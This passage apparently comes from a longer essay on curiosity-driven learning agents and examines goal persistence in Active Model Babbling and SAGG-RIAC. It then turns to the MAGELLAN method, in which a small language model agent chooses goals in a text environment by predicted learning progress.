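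The critic has a stronger point about how little the *order* varies. With the simulated arm, progress follows the chain from hand to stick to toy. On the physical robot, the left joystick usually becomes interesting before the right one because it is easier to reach. An agent's history affects when it takes up an object more than which object it takes up next, because the scene offers few alternatives. CURIOUS had more freedom, since it learned its two hardest skills in an order that varied from run to run.

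### How long a target lasts

People usually stick with a goal for a while after setting it. Someone who decides to reach the top of a hill and forgets about it ten seconds later hardly had the goal. In 1990, the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined a persistent goal as one that an agent gives up only when it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will.

An Active Model Babbling agent keeps each target for a single roll-out, even if it misses. Once a movement starts, the target has no effect until the agent scores the result. In a ten-second Minecraft episode, the agent uses the target to find a suitable neural network in its memory, and that network then controls the movement. The network receives the positions of the objects at every step, so it can respond to what is happening, but it doesn't receive the target. The two arms have even less room to adjust,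 because the agent sets all 20 motor parameters before the arm starts to move.

SAGG-RIAC shows more persistence. In one run, Baranes and Oudeyer's simulated arm made 30,000 small movements for about 250 targets, an average of 120 each. When a step went wrong, the arm improved its local model and then continued towards the same target.

The arm stopped when it reached the target or ran out of time. Stopping on arrival fits Cohen and Levesque's definition. The time limit fits less well because the program didn't test whether the target was impossible. Two targets equally far from the arm's starting position got the same limit, even if one was merely difficult and the other was beyond the arm's reach. The rule Baranes and Oudeyer added for very large spaces comes closer to such a test because it took into account whether the arm was getting nearer.

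Neither program is designed to return to exactly the same target. SAGG-RIAC's third mode comes closest, by placing a new target near one where the arm did badly.

Active Model Babbling is more persistent about objects than about targets. If the stick has a 61% chance of selection each time, the agent will practise with it for an average of

1 / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 2.6

attempts in a row before switching to something else. But it will keep coming back to the stick, possibly for thousands of attempts, until its progress stops. Progress can stop because the agent has mastered the stick or because it can't get any better. These are rough counterparts of the two conditions under which Cohen and Levesque's agent gives up a goal. "Get better at moving the stick" therefore behaves more like a lasting goal than "move the stick to (0.4, 0.9)" does.

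The comparison is limited, because the agent doesn't represent getting better at moving the stick as something to achieve. It only keeps an average that makes it more likely to choose the stick again.

If a goal has to last, the targets of SAGG-RIAC are better candidates for goals than those of Active Model Babbling. Engineers supplied the goal space in both cases, so this difference doesn't depend on who supplied it. Commitment can show that an agent has a goal without showing that the agent set it. A runner, for example, may train for years to reach a qualifying time set by a sports federation.

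### Choosing individual goals with MAGELLAN

Active Model Babbling estimates progress only for whole objects. In *MAGELLAN*, Loris Gaven and colleagues developed a way to estimate progress for individual goals, even when there are too many to test one by one. They used it to train an agent built on a small language model with 248 million parameters.

The agent acts in Little-Zoo, a text-only environment. It reads a description of the scene and selects one of eight actions, such as moving to an object or grasping it. A goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a starting scene. Growing a lion takes several steps, including growing plants with water, so "grow lion" is impossible in a scene without water.

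There are about 20 million combinations of instruction and scene. For the main training runs, Gaven and colleagues used 25,000 of them, in the same proportions as in the full set:

| Kind of goal | Share | Number out of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | 20,000 |
| Grasp an object | 16% | 4,000 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 800 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 175 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 25 |

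Like the earlier architectures, MAGELLAN uses past improvement to estimate how much more practice would help. Gaven and colleagues trained a second version of the same language model to read a goal and predict the agent's chance of success. The program also keeps earlier versions of this predictor and calculates

progress on goal g = |predicted success now − success predicted by the earlier version|

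If the current version gives the agent a 30% chance of growing a certain plant and the earlier version gives it 10%, progress is 0.2. As in SAGG-RIAC and CURIOUS, the agent also practices a goal more when its competence at that goal falls. It picks a share of its goals at random, starting at 100% and falling to 20%, and selects the rest in proportion to their progress.

The predictor's main advantage is that it can apply what it learns about one goal to others. When the agent succeeds in growing one plant, training on that result also changes the predictions for similar goals that the agent has never tried. A separate record for each goal can't do this. With 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes, each goal would get an average of only 20 attempts, which is very few for detecting a change in its success rate.

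Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three alternatives, using eight runs for each:

- picking goals at random
- choosing by progress, with a separate record for each goal
- choosing by progress, with one record for each group of goals that experts had put together

MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of possible goal. The agent with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, although the two estimated their own competence about equally well. Gaven and colleagues attribute the faster learning to how the agent explored. When it explored at random, it first picked one of five groups, and the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group. About 20% of its random selections were therefore impossible goals, compared with 80% for MAGELLAN. About 20% were goals of growing a carnivore, compared with 0.1%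 for MAGELLAN.

As with the distractors, choosing goals by progress did much better than picking them at random when most of the given goals were worthless, and using outside knowledge about which ones to avoid did better still.

MAGELLAN's predictions for goals the agent hadn't trained on differed from the actual success rate by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.09 with expert groups and 0.53 with separate records, where the estimated competence on any new goal was zero.

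In another experiment, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training. In one case, the agent had been making rapid progress on growing carnivores. MAGELLAN identified similar goals in the new set, so the agent practised those and did about as well as with the expert-group method. In another case, the agent had stopped making progress on any goal, so the old estimates gave no guidance, and the expert groups again helped the agent find useful goals faster.

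These experiments used a small model in a simple environment, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to open-ended learning in the real world. The experiments do show that an agent can choose among individual goals using what it has learned. Its basis for choosing also looks a little more like a reason than Active Model Babbling's average does, because the predictor estimates what the agent can do, and that estimate can be right or wrong about a goal the agent has never attempted. In one run, for example, the predictor wrongly grouped a few goals of growing a carnivore with the impossible ones.

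In another respect, this agent does less than the earlier robots, because it didn't construct new targets or functions to score them. The experimenters gave it a finite set of goals, and the environment determined whether it had succeeded. When the experimenters replaced the set, the agent continued with the new one. Gaven and colleagues nevertheless describe their work as research on autotelic agents. In the developers' sense of "generate", an Active Model Babbling agent generates every target but uses its progress only to choose the object. MAGELLAN's agent uses its progress to choose the goal itself but doesn't generate any targets.
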